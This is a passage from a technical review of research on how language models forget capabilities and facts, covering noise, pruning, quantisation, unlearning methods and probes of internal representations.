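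To find the cause, they trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, more in models trained on more tokens. They found the same trend when they fine-tuned the models on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate.

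Springer and colleagues also prove that this happens in a much simpler network with two linear layers, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the error by σ². If the weights then receive noise with a standard deviation of γ, the pattern adds about 2*d*γ²σ to the error, where *d* is the number of inputs. Learning the pattern therefore reduces the error overall only if σ is greater than 2*d*γ².

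With 100 inputs and a γ of 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A pattern of strength 2 lowers the error by 4 and adds 1 back through noise, while a pattern of strength 0.2 lowers it by 0.04 and adds back 0.1. If language models work similarly, the fragile skills would be the ones that rely on weak patterns learned late in pre-training. This goes beyond what the experiments show, because perplexity on web text averages over everything the model has learned.

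Chen and colleagues report the opposite, that basins widen throughout pre-training. But they trained a small GPT-2 model on roughly 160 tokens per weight, while Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-weight models on between about 130 and 4,300, so the two sets of experiments barely overlap. Basins might widen at first and narrow later. By Springer and colleagues' figures, Meta trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on about 260 tokens per weight, near the lower end of the range for their 30-million-weight models.

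### Capacity and drift

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different reason why heavily trained models forget more: they run out of room. The paper cites estimates that a language model can store about two to four bits per weight. In one experiment, the researchers taught Spanish to small models pre-trained on English, while penalising changes to the models' existing behaviour. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by losing some of its English.

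Limited storage capacity is unlikely to explain the random-label results. Storing one of two answers to each of 1,000 questions takes at most 1,000 bits, and by these estimates Llama 2 can store at least 14 billion bits. Llama 2 was also trained on far fewer tokens per weight than the model that ran out of capacity.

Drift is a more plausible cause. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on its earlier data, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to keep those outputs fixed. They had the model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text during fine-tuning. When they taught a one-billion-weight Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware, the penalty almost entirely prevented forgetting on MMLU, ARC Challenge and a test of common sense.

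In separate experiments with small models, mixing earlier text into the training data also prevented most of the forgetting, even at high learning rates, which normally increase forgetting. So fine-tuning can destroy a capability that would have survived if the training had also preserved the model's other outputs. Random-label fine-tuning does nothing to preserve them, which could be why labels from one task do so much damage to others. But drift can explain why some tasks are damaged more than others only if tasks also differ in how much drift it takes to damage them.

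### Which tasks fail first

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tested whether tasks differ in this way. They randomly damaged eight chat models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights in four ways: adding noise to the weights, setting some of them to zero, disabling neurons and removing layers. They also applied three methods that developers use to make models cheaper to run. Wanda and SparseGPT prune the model by deleting the weights that seem least important, and GPTQ quantises it by storing each weight with less precision.

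For each of 16 tasks in several answer formats, they fitted the formula

*c* = e^(−*nh*)

where *c* is the share of its above-chance score that the model keeps, *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of the task in that format. If *n* is 1 for one task and 3 for another, damage that leaves 80% of the first score will leave 51% of the second. On a two-choice task, 1 − *c* is the same as the forget ratio, except that the undamaged model takes the place of the fine-tuned one. Researchers could therefore put results from noise and from random labels on the same scale.

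The tasks failed in nearly the same order under all four kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 within each model. Between models, the median correlations for the same kind of damage ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. Each model's tasks also failed in a similar order under pruning and quantisation as under random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875. This is good evidence that short-answer tasks differ in fragility.

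There were two exceptions. The order of tasks under GPTQ hardly agreed between models, with a correlation of 0.095. Tasks with long answers, such as programming and step-by-step mathematics, also didn't reliably keep their place in the order when Wang and Bagci switched from noise to pruning. This makes it risky to apply the basin results for HumanEval and GSM8K to two-choice tasks.

Much of the fragility of short-answer tasks seems to come from low confidence. The average margin in the undamaged model explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks, and it predicted fragility better than accuracy did in six of seven models. On average, doubling the margin reduced fragility to about a quarter. But the margin doesn't fully explain which tasks are fragile. The ranking of tasks by fragility correlated at 0.95 between models, and still at 0.68 after Wang and Bagci removed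 the part that the margin explains.

Confidence predicted forgetting much less well in the random-label experiment than when noise was added to the weights. If training on random labels were like adding noise, confidence should have predicted forgetting about equally well in both cases. The relationship in the random-label experiment may look weaker than it is because eight tasks tied at chance, or because it is uncertain which version of the model Zhang and colleagues measured. If neither explains the difference, it is another sign that random labels do something more specific than disturb the weights.

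The results for single questions are more alike. Confidence didn't predict which questions the model forgot after training on random labels, and the margin on a question hardly predicted which facts a model lost under compression (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). How often the answer appeared in a large collection of pre-training text predicted those losses better (0.23 to 0.37). For example, models tended to forget rarely mentioned capital cities first. This finding concerns single facts, but answer frequency could be one of the unidentified effects that Zhang and colleagues suspect at the level of individual questions.

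### Disagreements between pruning studies

Other pruning studies conflict on which tasks degrade first. *GRASPrune* (2026) reports that Llama models' scores fall quickly on GSM8K and MMLU but more smoothly on BoolQ and SciQ, and concludes that complex reasoning degrades first. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning tasks degrade most gracefully, with little loss in some larger models until pruning has removed 50% to 60% of the weights.

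Difficulty seems to matter in programming. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) counts the problems that a model solves at least once in 512 attempts. With 30% of the units in one type of layer removed, a Qwen model still solved 97.5% as many problems as before on HumanEval+, but only 67.6% as many on LiveCodeBench, which is harder. A second model showed the same pattern, although there were exceptions under another pruning method. This fits the idea that easier tasks have wider basins, but difficulty did not consistently predict forgetting under random labels.

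The damage also varies within a task. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned models that turn spoken or written requests into commands for household devices. Most of the models tolerated a little pruning but deteriorated sharply with more. They lost the specific details of a request before its general intention. The same model could therefore look robust on a benchmark that tests only the general intention and fragile on one that tests the details.

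Even within a single study, the same kind of task can be fragile when researchers change which weights they delete but robust when they change how many. Some pruning methods choose which weights to delete by running the model on a sample of text. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that the choice of text affected sentiment classification a great deal and question answering much less. Yet accuracy on IMDB film reviews, a sentiment classification test, was relatively stable as the share of deleted weights changed.

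Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Suppose damage lowers accuracy from 80% to 65% on two tasks. The model has lost half of its above-chance score if the task is a two-choice test, where guessing scores 50%, but less than a fifth if the task requires written answers that it could never guess. Wang and Bagci were able to recalculate 13 published rankings, either correcting for chance or comparing only tasks with the same answer format. In nine of them, the reported difference between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed.

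### Comparing noise with random labels

Zhang and colleagues report no experiment with weight noise, and Wang and Bagci did no fine-tuning, so neither study compares the two rankings. Wang and Bagci also tested no entailment tasks, the tasks whose results fragility would most need to explain.

Their studies have only four tasks in common. After training on random labels, the model did best on SciQ, then PIQA, and was at chance on ARC Challenge and BoolQ. Because of that tie, two of the 24 possible orders of the four tasks fit these results, so even perfect agreement with the noise ranking would happen by chance one time in 12. The studies also differ in the form of their questions. When the models in Wang and Bagci's study had to write an answer to an ARC or PIQA question, they wrote the letter of an option rather than its text.

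Such a comparison could easily mislead for BoolQ, because a two-choice score has little room to fall and a smooth decline can hide a large loss. In *GRASPrune*, which includes the same 7-billion-weight Llama 2, BoolQ and SciQ both held up fairly well under pruning. Since random labels affected the two tasks differently, this seems to be evidence against fragility as the explanation. But Wang and Bagci corrected for chance in the results of Men and colleagues, who removed whole layers from language models, and found that BoolQ lost 55% to 61% of its above-chance score in models with 13 billion weights. Summarisation, which had collapsed in the smaller models, lost only 25% to 39%. By that measure BoolQ is fragile, as the explanation requires.

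## Unlearning single facts: which are easy and which are hard to remove

When Wang and Bagci compressed their models, facts with rare answers tended to disappear first. In deliberate unlearning, too, the same method can remove one fact and leave another almost untouched. Several studies have compared items within one model to find out why. They mostly concern facts, pictures and memorised text, and mostly test whether the model forgets the items in the forget set. For skills, the question is why forgetting generalises to new questions on some tasks and not on others. The studies are still useful here because a model's confidence should depend on how strongly it has learned something, and some of them also measured how the model represents the items.

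### How often the model has seen a fact

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether frequent facts are harder to unlearn than rare ones. They invented 10,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained GPT-2 models of 20 to 210 million weights from scratch on their biographies. A sixth of the people had ten times as many biographies each as the rest, with the same facts worded differently. The models were also trained to answer questions about half of the people. After training, they correctly answered about 80% of the questions about the other half, whether those people had many biographies or few.

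The researchers then trained the models to unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the rare group. Gradient ascent brought accuracy on these questions below 20% in both groups, at a similar pace. The groups differed only when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography and had it fill in the missing fact. In the smallest model, completion accuracy for employers stayed about 20 points higher in the frequent group than in the rare one. Frequent facts also survived better in the larger models, and with SimNPO, a method whose updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Refusal training was the exception, as a model trained to reply "I don't know" still scored at least 98% on completing biographies from either group.

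Frequency therefore made little difference in the format that the researchers used for unlearning, but it affected how much of the fact survived in another format. The random-label experiment trained and tested its model in a single format, so it corresponds to the same-format result.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose pre-training text is public. They used questions about capitals, book authors and a mixture of Wikipedia facts, and counted how often the two names in each fact occur within 200 tokens of each other in that text. China and Beijing occur together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. For each kind of question, they unlearned either 100 frequent facts or 100 rare ones, and the typical frequent fact occurred at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. When unlearning did the same damage to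 other abilities, the model usually still knew more of the frequent facts than the rare ones when tested with reworded questions. Where it stopped giving the answers to frequent facts, it still scored at least 99% when it only had to judge those answers true or false.

That last figure may overstate the model's memory. As Krishnan and colleagues describe it, the true-or-false test used only correct answers, so a model that always picked "True" would also score 100%. Real facts also differ in more than frequency. A model stores much more information about China than about Aruba, and it may be able to infer from the rest that the capital is Beijing. The invented biographies are better evidence for an effect of frequency, because nothing else distinguishes the two groups of people.

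### Frequent and memorised are different things

Earlier work looked at memorisation instead of frequency. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, used image classifiers and gave every training picture a memorisation score:

memorisation = P(correct label | picture in the training data) − P(correct label | picture left out)

"Correct" here means matching the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" may score close to 1, because only a model trained on that picture would call it a dog. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to 0. With most methods, forget sets of 3,000 barely memorised pictures were the easiest to unlearn, and sets of highly memorised ones the hardest.

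This result almost contradicts the frequency result, though the two look similar. A fact that appears in millions of documents has a memorisation score near 0, because leaving out one document changes nothing. Zhao and colleagues count such items as easy to unlearn because they judge unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. The retrained model still recognises an ordinary cat, so a method that does nothing is already close to perfect. If the target is chance level, as in the experiments on skills, the same items, such as the question about plants and carbon dioxide, may well be the hardest.

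The trend was reversed for two methods in the study, which train the model on random labels. They did worst on the barely memorised pictures because they pushed accuracy on those pictures below that of the retrained model. This is a failure if the goal is to match the retrained model, but a developer who wants the model to lose a skill would welcome it.

In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (2024), Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues studied how memorisation relates to difficulty. They trained a translation model with 220 million weights on data that included sets of 512 English-German sentence pairs, which appeared once, 10 times or 100 times. They defined a pair's difficulty as its loss (negative log-probability) in a model that was not trained on it, and its memorisation as the increase in its log-probability from training on it. Memorisation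 and difficulty were weakly correlated for pairs that appeared once and strongly correlated for pairs that appeared 100 times.

The strong correlation is nearly inevitable. If 100 repetitions bring every pair down to a loss of about 2, the loss falls by about 58 for a pair that would otherwise have had a loss of 60, and by about 28 for one that would have had 30. The evidence on unlearning itself is less clear. Baluta and colleagues report that more difficult pairs offered a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality, but in their overview of the same experiments they describe difficult examples as more damaging to unlearn.

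### Facts the model can work out from others

A model may also retain a fact because it can infer it from other facts it still knows. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* using two chat models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. For each model, they chose 200 facts it knew. After unlearning, they searched the model for related facts that connect the two names in the target fact in up to three steps. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how firmly one could infer the target from what was left. Their effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating.

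One fact targeted for unlearning was that the architects B+H created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned this high confidence. But it still linked B+H to a property company, and that company to the building, so the judge could infer the targeted fact. In most settings, counting such inferences lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20% compared with asking about the targeted facts alone. For example, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for a version of Llama 3 with all its weights retrained by gradient ascent on questions and answers.

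The study also varied how confident the model had to be in a related fact for that fact to count as known. With a stricter threshold, fewer related facts counted and unlearning looked more effective. Facts that the model is less confident about can therefore still reveal a target. The study could hardly have tested whether targets held with less confidence are easier to remove, because Wei and colleagues had selected all 200 targets for high confidence.

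One of the five methods trained the model on random labels, using random tokens rather than one of two answers. Over eight combinations of model, training format and type of fine-tuning, it lowered the rating for the target facts by only 2% to 18%, and at least 88% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. SCRUB, which trains a model to differ from its original outputs on the forget set and match them elsewhere, lowered the target rating by up to 96% in both models. In those runs it also changed more than a third of the neighbouring answers in Qwen2.5 and most of them in Llama 3. The random-label runs may have been too short, since they lasted only ten epochs, a tenth of the maximum in the experiment on skills.

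### Facts from fine-tuning and from pre-training

If connections protect a fact, a newly added fact should be easier to remove. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained knowledge of real faces and landmarks with newly added knowledge in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two models that accept both pictures and text. They fine-tuned the models on 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks, then unlearned real and invented items with identical settings. With NPO, a cautious variant of gradient ascent, performance on the invented items dropped sharply within the first epoch, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some removed almost nothing and others ruined the model.

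Chew and colleagues also offer a proof that removing pre-trained knowledge must damage other knowledge. Under their assumptions,

damage ≥ μγ² / (2*K*²) − ε₀γ / *K*

where γ is how far the score on the target has to fall and *K* is the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The constant μ describes how steeply other knowledge declines as the weights move away from their original values, and ε₀ allows for the small gain that some directions might bring. If γ is 2, *K* is 1, μ is 0.5 and ε₀ is 0.1, the damage is at least 0.8. If γ doubles, it is at least 3.6.

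For fine-tuned knowledge, the minimum damage is zero almost by definition, because the developer could restore the weights from before fine-tuning. For pre-trained knowledge, the proof assumes most of its conclusion by assuming that moving the weights in any direction carries a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. It also fits poorly with the basins that Chen and colleagues found, where large random changes to the weights barely affected performance.

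The empirical result is more relevant to skills. On the in-between tasks, Llama 2 kept part of its gains from the first round of fine-tuning even after training on random labels, which should not have happened if recent learning were always quickly lost. Skills may differ from facts in this respect, or the small steps of the second round may explain the difference. Chew and colleagues used LoRA both to add the invented facts and to remove them, and they note that training all the weights might give different results.

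The result is also a reason for caution about TOFU, a popular benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. Researchers must fine-tune a model on these pairs before they can unlearn any of them. Two of the studies of internal structure below use TOFU for their language models, so their findings may not apply to knowledge learned in pre-training.

### Overlap between what should go and what should stay

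Besides memorisation, Zhao and colleagues studied how far the forget set overlaps with the retained data in the model's representations. Their *entanglement score* is

(*V*_forget + *V*_retain) / ½(*d*²_forget + *d*²_retain)

Each *V* is the total variance of one set, and each *d* is the distance from that set's centre to the centre of all the data. Suppose both variances are 10. If each centre lies 1 unit from the overall centre, the score is 20. If each lies only 0.1 units away, the two sets almost coincide and the score is 2,000. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the researchers built forget sets with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

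Every method did worse on the most entangled forget sets than on the least entangled ones, and methods that train on random labels did very badly when entanglement was high. Zhao and colleagues suspect that when such a method forces a wrong label on one picture, nearby pictures take on the wrong label too. In their experiments this harms performance on the retained data, which includes the nearby pictures. If the neighbour were a new question from a task the model should forget, the same effect would be the generalisation the developer wants. The result is some of the better support for the idea that forgetting spreads between items with similar representations, although it comes from image classifiers and the mechanism is a conjecture.

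The score can't predict how well forgetting generalises within a task, because the trained and new questions are two samples from the same distribution. When that distribution is more spread out, the variances are larger, but the centres of the two samples also land further apart by chance, and the two effects cancel. For two samples of *n* questions each, the score is about 4*n* regardless of the spread. It therefore measures something different from the total variance that Zhang and colleagues compared across tasks.

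### Models that generalise late

*Grokking* is a pattern in which a model first fits its training data while doing poorly on new data, and then begins to generalise after much more training. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared image classifiers from before and after this transition. On CIFAR-10, the forget set was a share of the pictures from two of the ten classes. With SCRUB and a forget share of 15%, the results for ResNet, a standard image network, were:

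| | Before grokking | After grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set, before unlearning | 86.3% | 100% |
| Forget set, after unlearning | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| Retained pictures, after unlearning | 78.5% | 89.7% |
| New pictures, after unlearning | 73.1% | 81.9% |

The model from after the transition lost much more accuracy on the forget set. Its final accuracy there was 79.5%, close to its 81.9% on new pictures, so it seems to treat the forgotten pictures much like new ones. It lost its memory of particular pictures but could still recognise most of them the way it recognises any new picture, so the forgetting did not spread to the skill.

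Gradient measurements support the same conclusion. The cosine similarity between the gradients of forget and retained pictures was 0.999 before grokking, so nearly any step affected both alike, and 0.426 afterwards. Liang and Li conclude that grokked models keep different kinds of data more separate, which makes forgetting more selective. However, most of the retained pictures belong to the other eight classes, so the figure is little evidence of how similar the gradients are for two pictures of the same class. Those gradients might have stayed as similar or become more so, which would help forgetting spread through the class while protecting the other classes.

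The evidence is less direct in a language model. Liang and Li fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on TOFU for 100 epochs. The model never grokked as a whole, so they looked for single examples that had "locally" grokked. They counted an example as grokked if its loss barely fell after epoch 20 (typically by less than 0.01), and as ungrokked if it fell by more than 0.5. They unlearned 50 to 200 examples of one kind at a time and measured *extraction strength*, which is higher when an attacker can more easily get the stored answers out of the model.

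With gradient ascent on 50 examples, extraction strength fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for the grokked examples and only to 0.518 for the others. The grokked examples were unlearned more effectively in all 24 combinations of method and forget set size, though sometimes only slightly. The table should be read with some caution because it gives identical figures for gradient ascent and preference optimisation at 150 examples, probably because of a copying error.

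"Grokked" overstates what the criterion shows, which is only that the model learned these examples early. Liang and Li did not test whether it had generalised from them to new questions. The model may have learned them early just because the answers were predictable. If many of the answers follow a common pattern, a step that lowers the probability of one will lower the others, and the whole set will be easy to unlearn together. That would fit the idea that forgetting spreads among items the model treats alike. It would also explain why items learned early were easy to remove while frequent facts were hard, since repeating a biography strengthens one person's facts, whereas a shared pattern links the answers of many people. Neither study tested whether shared patterns explain the difference.

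### Shallow and deep circuits

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked for the difference in the model's *circuits*. A circuit is the set of connections between components that matter most for a given answer. To find it, the researchers estimate how much the output would change if they altered the signal along each connection. They then compare an item's circuit with two reference circuits, one from items that were easy to unlearn and one from items that resisted:

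difficulty = (1 − *s*_easy) / [(1 − *s*_easy) + (1 − *s*_hard)]

where each *s* is the item's similarity to one of the references. An item with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one gets a difficulty of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

Cheng and colleagues used this score to choose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, then unlearned each with the same settings. Efficacy is 100 minus a measure of how closely the model's answers still match the originals. It was 22 before unlearning.

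| Method | Usual forget set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

On average, the hard sets lowered the score by 14.1 points and the easy sets raised it by 3.3. The paper refers to five methods, but these averages come from these four. Easy items relied on shorter and shallower paths through the model, while hard items relied on longer paths closer to the output.

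The score predicts how hard an item will be to unlearn before anyone tries to unlearn it. As an explanation, it is partly circular, because the hard reference circuit comes from items that had already resisted unlearning. Depth may also be a by-product of something else, such as how unusual the answer is. Cheng and colleagues checked that the items in each set don't share an obvious topic or vocabulary. They did not test whether forgetting an easy item affects answers to new questions more than forgetting a hard one does, which we would need to know for skills.

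### From removing facts to removing skills

How hard an item is to remove doesn't determine how far its removal spreads. In the random-label experiment, the model learned to guess on the training questions even for tasks like ARC Easy. A strongly learned item takes more training to remove, and the extra training also affects other items with similar gradients. So a forget set that is hard to remove could cause more forgetting of those other items, unless they are equally hard to remove.

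Two of the studies measured how far forgetting spreads. When Baluta and colleagues unlearned sentence pairs that their translation model had seen 100 times, the model also partly forgot similar pairs that it had seen once. Their measure hardly changed for similar pairs from outside the training data, but it wouldn't reflect a general decline in translation because it compares the loss on a pair with the loss on other unseen pairs. If both losses rise from 40 to 60, the measure stays the same although the model has become worse at translating. The quality of the model's translations of new sentences fell quickly when they unlearned ordinary sentence pairs, but hardly fell when they unlearned strings of random characters.

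Forgetting therefore affected a skill in this case, but only when the forget set consisted of examples of that skill. The other forget set was random strings, which have almost nothing in common with translation. Gradient ascent without a safeguard can also damage a model's language ability so badly that its translations fail for reasons unrelated to the forgotten pairs.

Chew and colleagues tested whether unlearning carries over to new pictures of the same people, landmarks, cars and fruits. After unlearning with RMU, which pushes the representations of the forget set towards a random point, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with new pictures fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. The forgetting barely carried over to questions that named the subject in words and had no picture, where accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. However, a new picture of a landmark still requires the same stored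 knowledge, whereas a new science question may require a different fact.

Frequency fits the confidence-based explanation reasonably well, since a model should have larger margins on facts it has seen more often. School science consists largely of facts that many texts repeat, which might be why ARC Easy survived and ARC Challenge did not. Llama 2's pre-training text isn't public, so outside researchers can't check this by counting how often each fact appears.

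Grammar doesn't fit this account well. Every sentence in the pre-training text gives a model practice in grammar, yet training on random labels reduced performance on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, to chance. Perhaps resistance to unlearning depends on how often the model has seen the question itself, and models rarely see anyone ask whether a sentence is grammatical. Similarly, the models trained on invented biographies could no longer answer the questions after unlearning, but they could still complete much of the text that contained the same facts, especially for the frequent group.

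Krishnan and colleagues found that strongly learned facts survive better, while Zhang and colleagues found that confidence did not predict which single questions the model forgot. These findings seem to conflict partly because the first study compared groups and the second compared single items. If the strength of learning had a correlation of 0.2 with how much of an item survives, it would account for only 4% of the variation, and a plot of single questions would show little visible pattern. But the averages of the strongest and weakest thirds would differ by about 0.44 standard deviations, which 100 items in each third are enough to detect. Krishnan and colleagues also chose groups whose frequencies differed tenfold or a hundredfold. Questions from one task probably differ much less in how strongly they were learned, especially after a round of training on the correct answers.

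The two studies also agree when facts are tested in the question format used for unlearning. In that format, Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent invented facts were no harder to suppress than rare ones. Their frequency effect appeared when they tested a different format, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. So the studies conflict mostly because they measured different things. But the confidence explanation still lacks support at the level of single questions, because none of the studies of single facts has shown that the answers with the smallest margins are the first to be lost on new questions.

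## Looking inside the model after forgetting

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the model's answers. When Llama 2 scores 50% on RTE after training on random labels, it may no longer be able to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Or it may still be able to tell in its middle layers, and training may only have changed the last steps that turn this into an answer. If the model loses more knowledge on some tasks than on others, we need to know why that knowledge is easier to destroy. But it may keep the knowledge on every task, and then we need to know why the knowledge stops affecting its answers on some of them.

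### What a linear probe can find

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tests what information a model's representations hold. The researcher runs a question and one of its answers through the model and records the representation *h* at a chosen layer. The probe then calculates

P(the answer is right) = *s*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *s* is the logistic function, *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, using pairs labelled right or wrong, and leaves the language model unchanged. The test uses new pairs. This is essential because a representation in Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, so with 1,000 training questions a probe could fit even meaningless labels perfectly.

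Suppose a representation has two numbers, and the first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If the model's final weights multiply that number by 2, the right answer has a margin of 4. If training on random labels cuts the multiplier to 0, the margin disappears and the model guesses. A probe would still separate right from wrong perfectly, because the first number hasn't changed.

Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to the fifth layer from the end after pre-training, after training on correct labels and after training on random labels. The probes did about equally well at all three stages, even on tasks where the model had begun to guess on new questions. So the tasks seem to differ mainly in whether the model's answers still reflect the information the probes detect, and much less in whether that information survives.

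The stopping rule makes this result less surprising. On the eight tasks that ended at chance, the probed models had only just reached that level, after very small changes to their weights, and more training might have erased more.

A probe learns from correct answers, so high accuracy shows only that a simple classifier can learn the task from the model's representations, not that the model could do the task. Fine-tuning on correct answers raised the pre-trained model's accuracy on almost every task, but probes did about as well before that training as after it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning aligns the model to a task without teaching it new capabilities.

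A model that never learned the target is a useful baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares image classifiers that had unlearned one class of pictures with a model retrained without that class. With four of the unlearning methods, probes still identified between 70% and 83% of the forgotten class, far more than in the retrained model. The paper treats probing as a useful check but not a complete account. There is no equivalent retrained model for school science.

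Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, made the test harder for memorised text. They fitted a probe to several memorised passages and tested it on another, so it had to detect memorisation in general. The probe still worked after five published unlearning methods. They could reduce a newly fitted probe's accuracy to chance in the middle layers, but this also somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

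Researchers have to intervene in the model to show that it can still use the information. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes adding a fixed vector to the representations of models that had unlearned facts about authors. The vector came from data about other authors, so it couldn't supply the missing facts, but adding it recovered more than half of the lost performance in English. This suggests that the later layers could still turn the remaining information into answers.

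### Right answers underneath wrong ones

Probes can also show what happens inside a model that has memorised wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". About 5% of the training answers were wrong, and a model could learn those only by memorising them.

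The addition model first learned to give the correct sums, even for problems with wrong labels, reaching nearly 100% accuracy by step 4,000. It began to memorise the wrong sums only after about step 5,000. To see what the model was computing by then, Du and colleagues applied its final readout to its earlier layers. For the mislabelled problems, the third of four layers gave the first digit of the correct sum about 50% of the time and the first digit of the memorised sum about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

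The model therefore kept calculating the right answer and overwrote it late in its computation. On the relationship questions, Du and colleagues removed the information about the intermediate person (Adam's mentor) from the representations. This made the model worse at producing the memorised wrong answers too, although it could in principle have stored those answers without identifying the mentor.

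This gives a possible mechanism for tasks like ARC Easy. If the model fits the random labels by adjusting its answers to particular questions at a late stage, the earlier steps can still work for every new question. But Du and colleagues used error rates of 2% to 10%, and they expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the rate rises. In random-label fine-tuning, half the labels are wrong, and the labels change every epoch.

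### An artificial grammar with known levels

The 2024 probes give one snapshot at the end of each stage. Luo and colleagues followed a model's output and its representations separately for up to ten million steps of fine-tuning. They used an artificial grammar so they would know exactly which rules the model had learned.

Each sequence in the grammar starts as a single symbol. Rules replace that symbol with two others, then each of those with two more, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. The first round is level 4, and the last, which produces the tokens, is level 1. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, each with six possible expansions at every level, which allows about 11 trillion sequences. No pair of symbols can come from two different parents, so anyone with the rules can work back from a sequence to the choices that produced it.

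Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token in these sequences. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. The new data left out the other three but didn't penalise them directly.

To measure output, the researchers had the model write thousands of sequences and counted how often each level used a deleted rule. To measure representations, they replaced one expansion in a sequence with a deleted one that stood for the same symbol, and checked whether the model still represented the two versions alike. They also fitted linear probes to sequences made with the retained rules, so the probes could not learn the deleted rules from their training data, and tested them on sequences that used deleted rules.

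The share of deleted rules in the output fell from one half to nearly zero at every level, first at level 1 and last at level 4. The representations barely changed during this time. They deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more steps, at similar times on the three levels measured.

The experiment also shows that the model still used the deleted rules after it had stopped expressing them. When Luo and colleagues gave it a context containing deleted rules, it predicted a permitted continuation almost as well as possible until the representations began to decay. When given the first half of such a sequence, it usually wrote a second half that fitted the first but contained almost no deleted rules.

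### Why higher levels take longer

The time before the model stops using deleted rules at level *ℓ* is roughly proportional to

*k*^(*ℓ*/2)

where *k* is the number of expansions retained for each symbol. With three retained, the relative times are 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9. Level 4 therefore takes about five times as long as level 1.

Luo and colleagues propose that the strength of the training signal sets this time. Removing a level-1 rule directly changes which tokens can follow each other. The effect of a level-4 rule on any one token passes through several further choices, each of which weakens it. If *m* is the original number of expansions, they estimate that the change in a token's probability is proportional to

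√(1/*k*^*ℓ* − 1/*m*^*ℓ*)

The simple formula for suppression times follows if *k* is much smaller than *m* and the time is inversely proportional to this change. But the experiment retained half the rules, and at that ratio the full expression gives a smaller difference between levels:

| Level | Relative time, simple formula | Compared with level 1 | Compared with level 1, full expression |
|---|---|---|---|
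| 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The measured curves line up well under the simple formula, but the reason for this pattern is less well established. Luo and colleagues say their argument is justified only for level 1. They also trained a version of the model with gradients fixed at their pre-trained values. It matched the real model's timing at level 1 but was slower at higher levels, so a theory with fixed gradient similarities would not fully explain how deeper rules disappear from the output.

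### Why the representations eventually decay

The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate. Luo and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that keeps the size of each step close to the learning rate η. If successive steps point the same way, the weights move a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the distance is only about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η when the steps point the same way and 1/η² when their directions are random.

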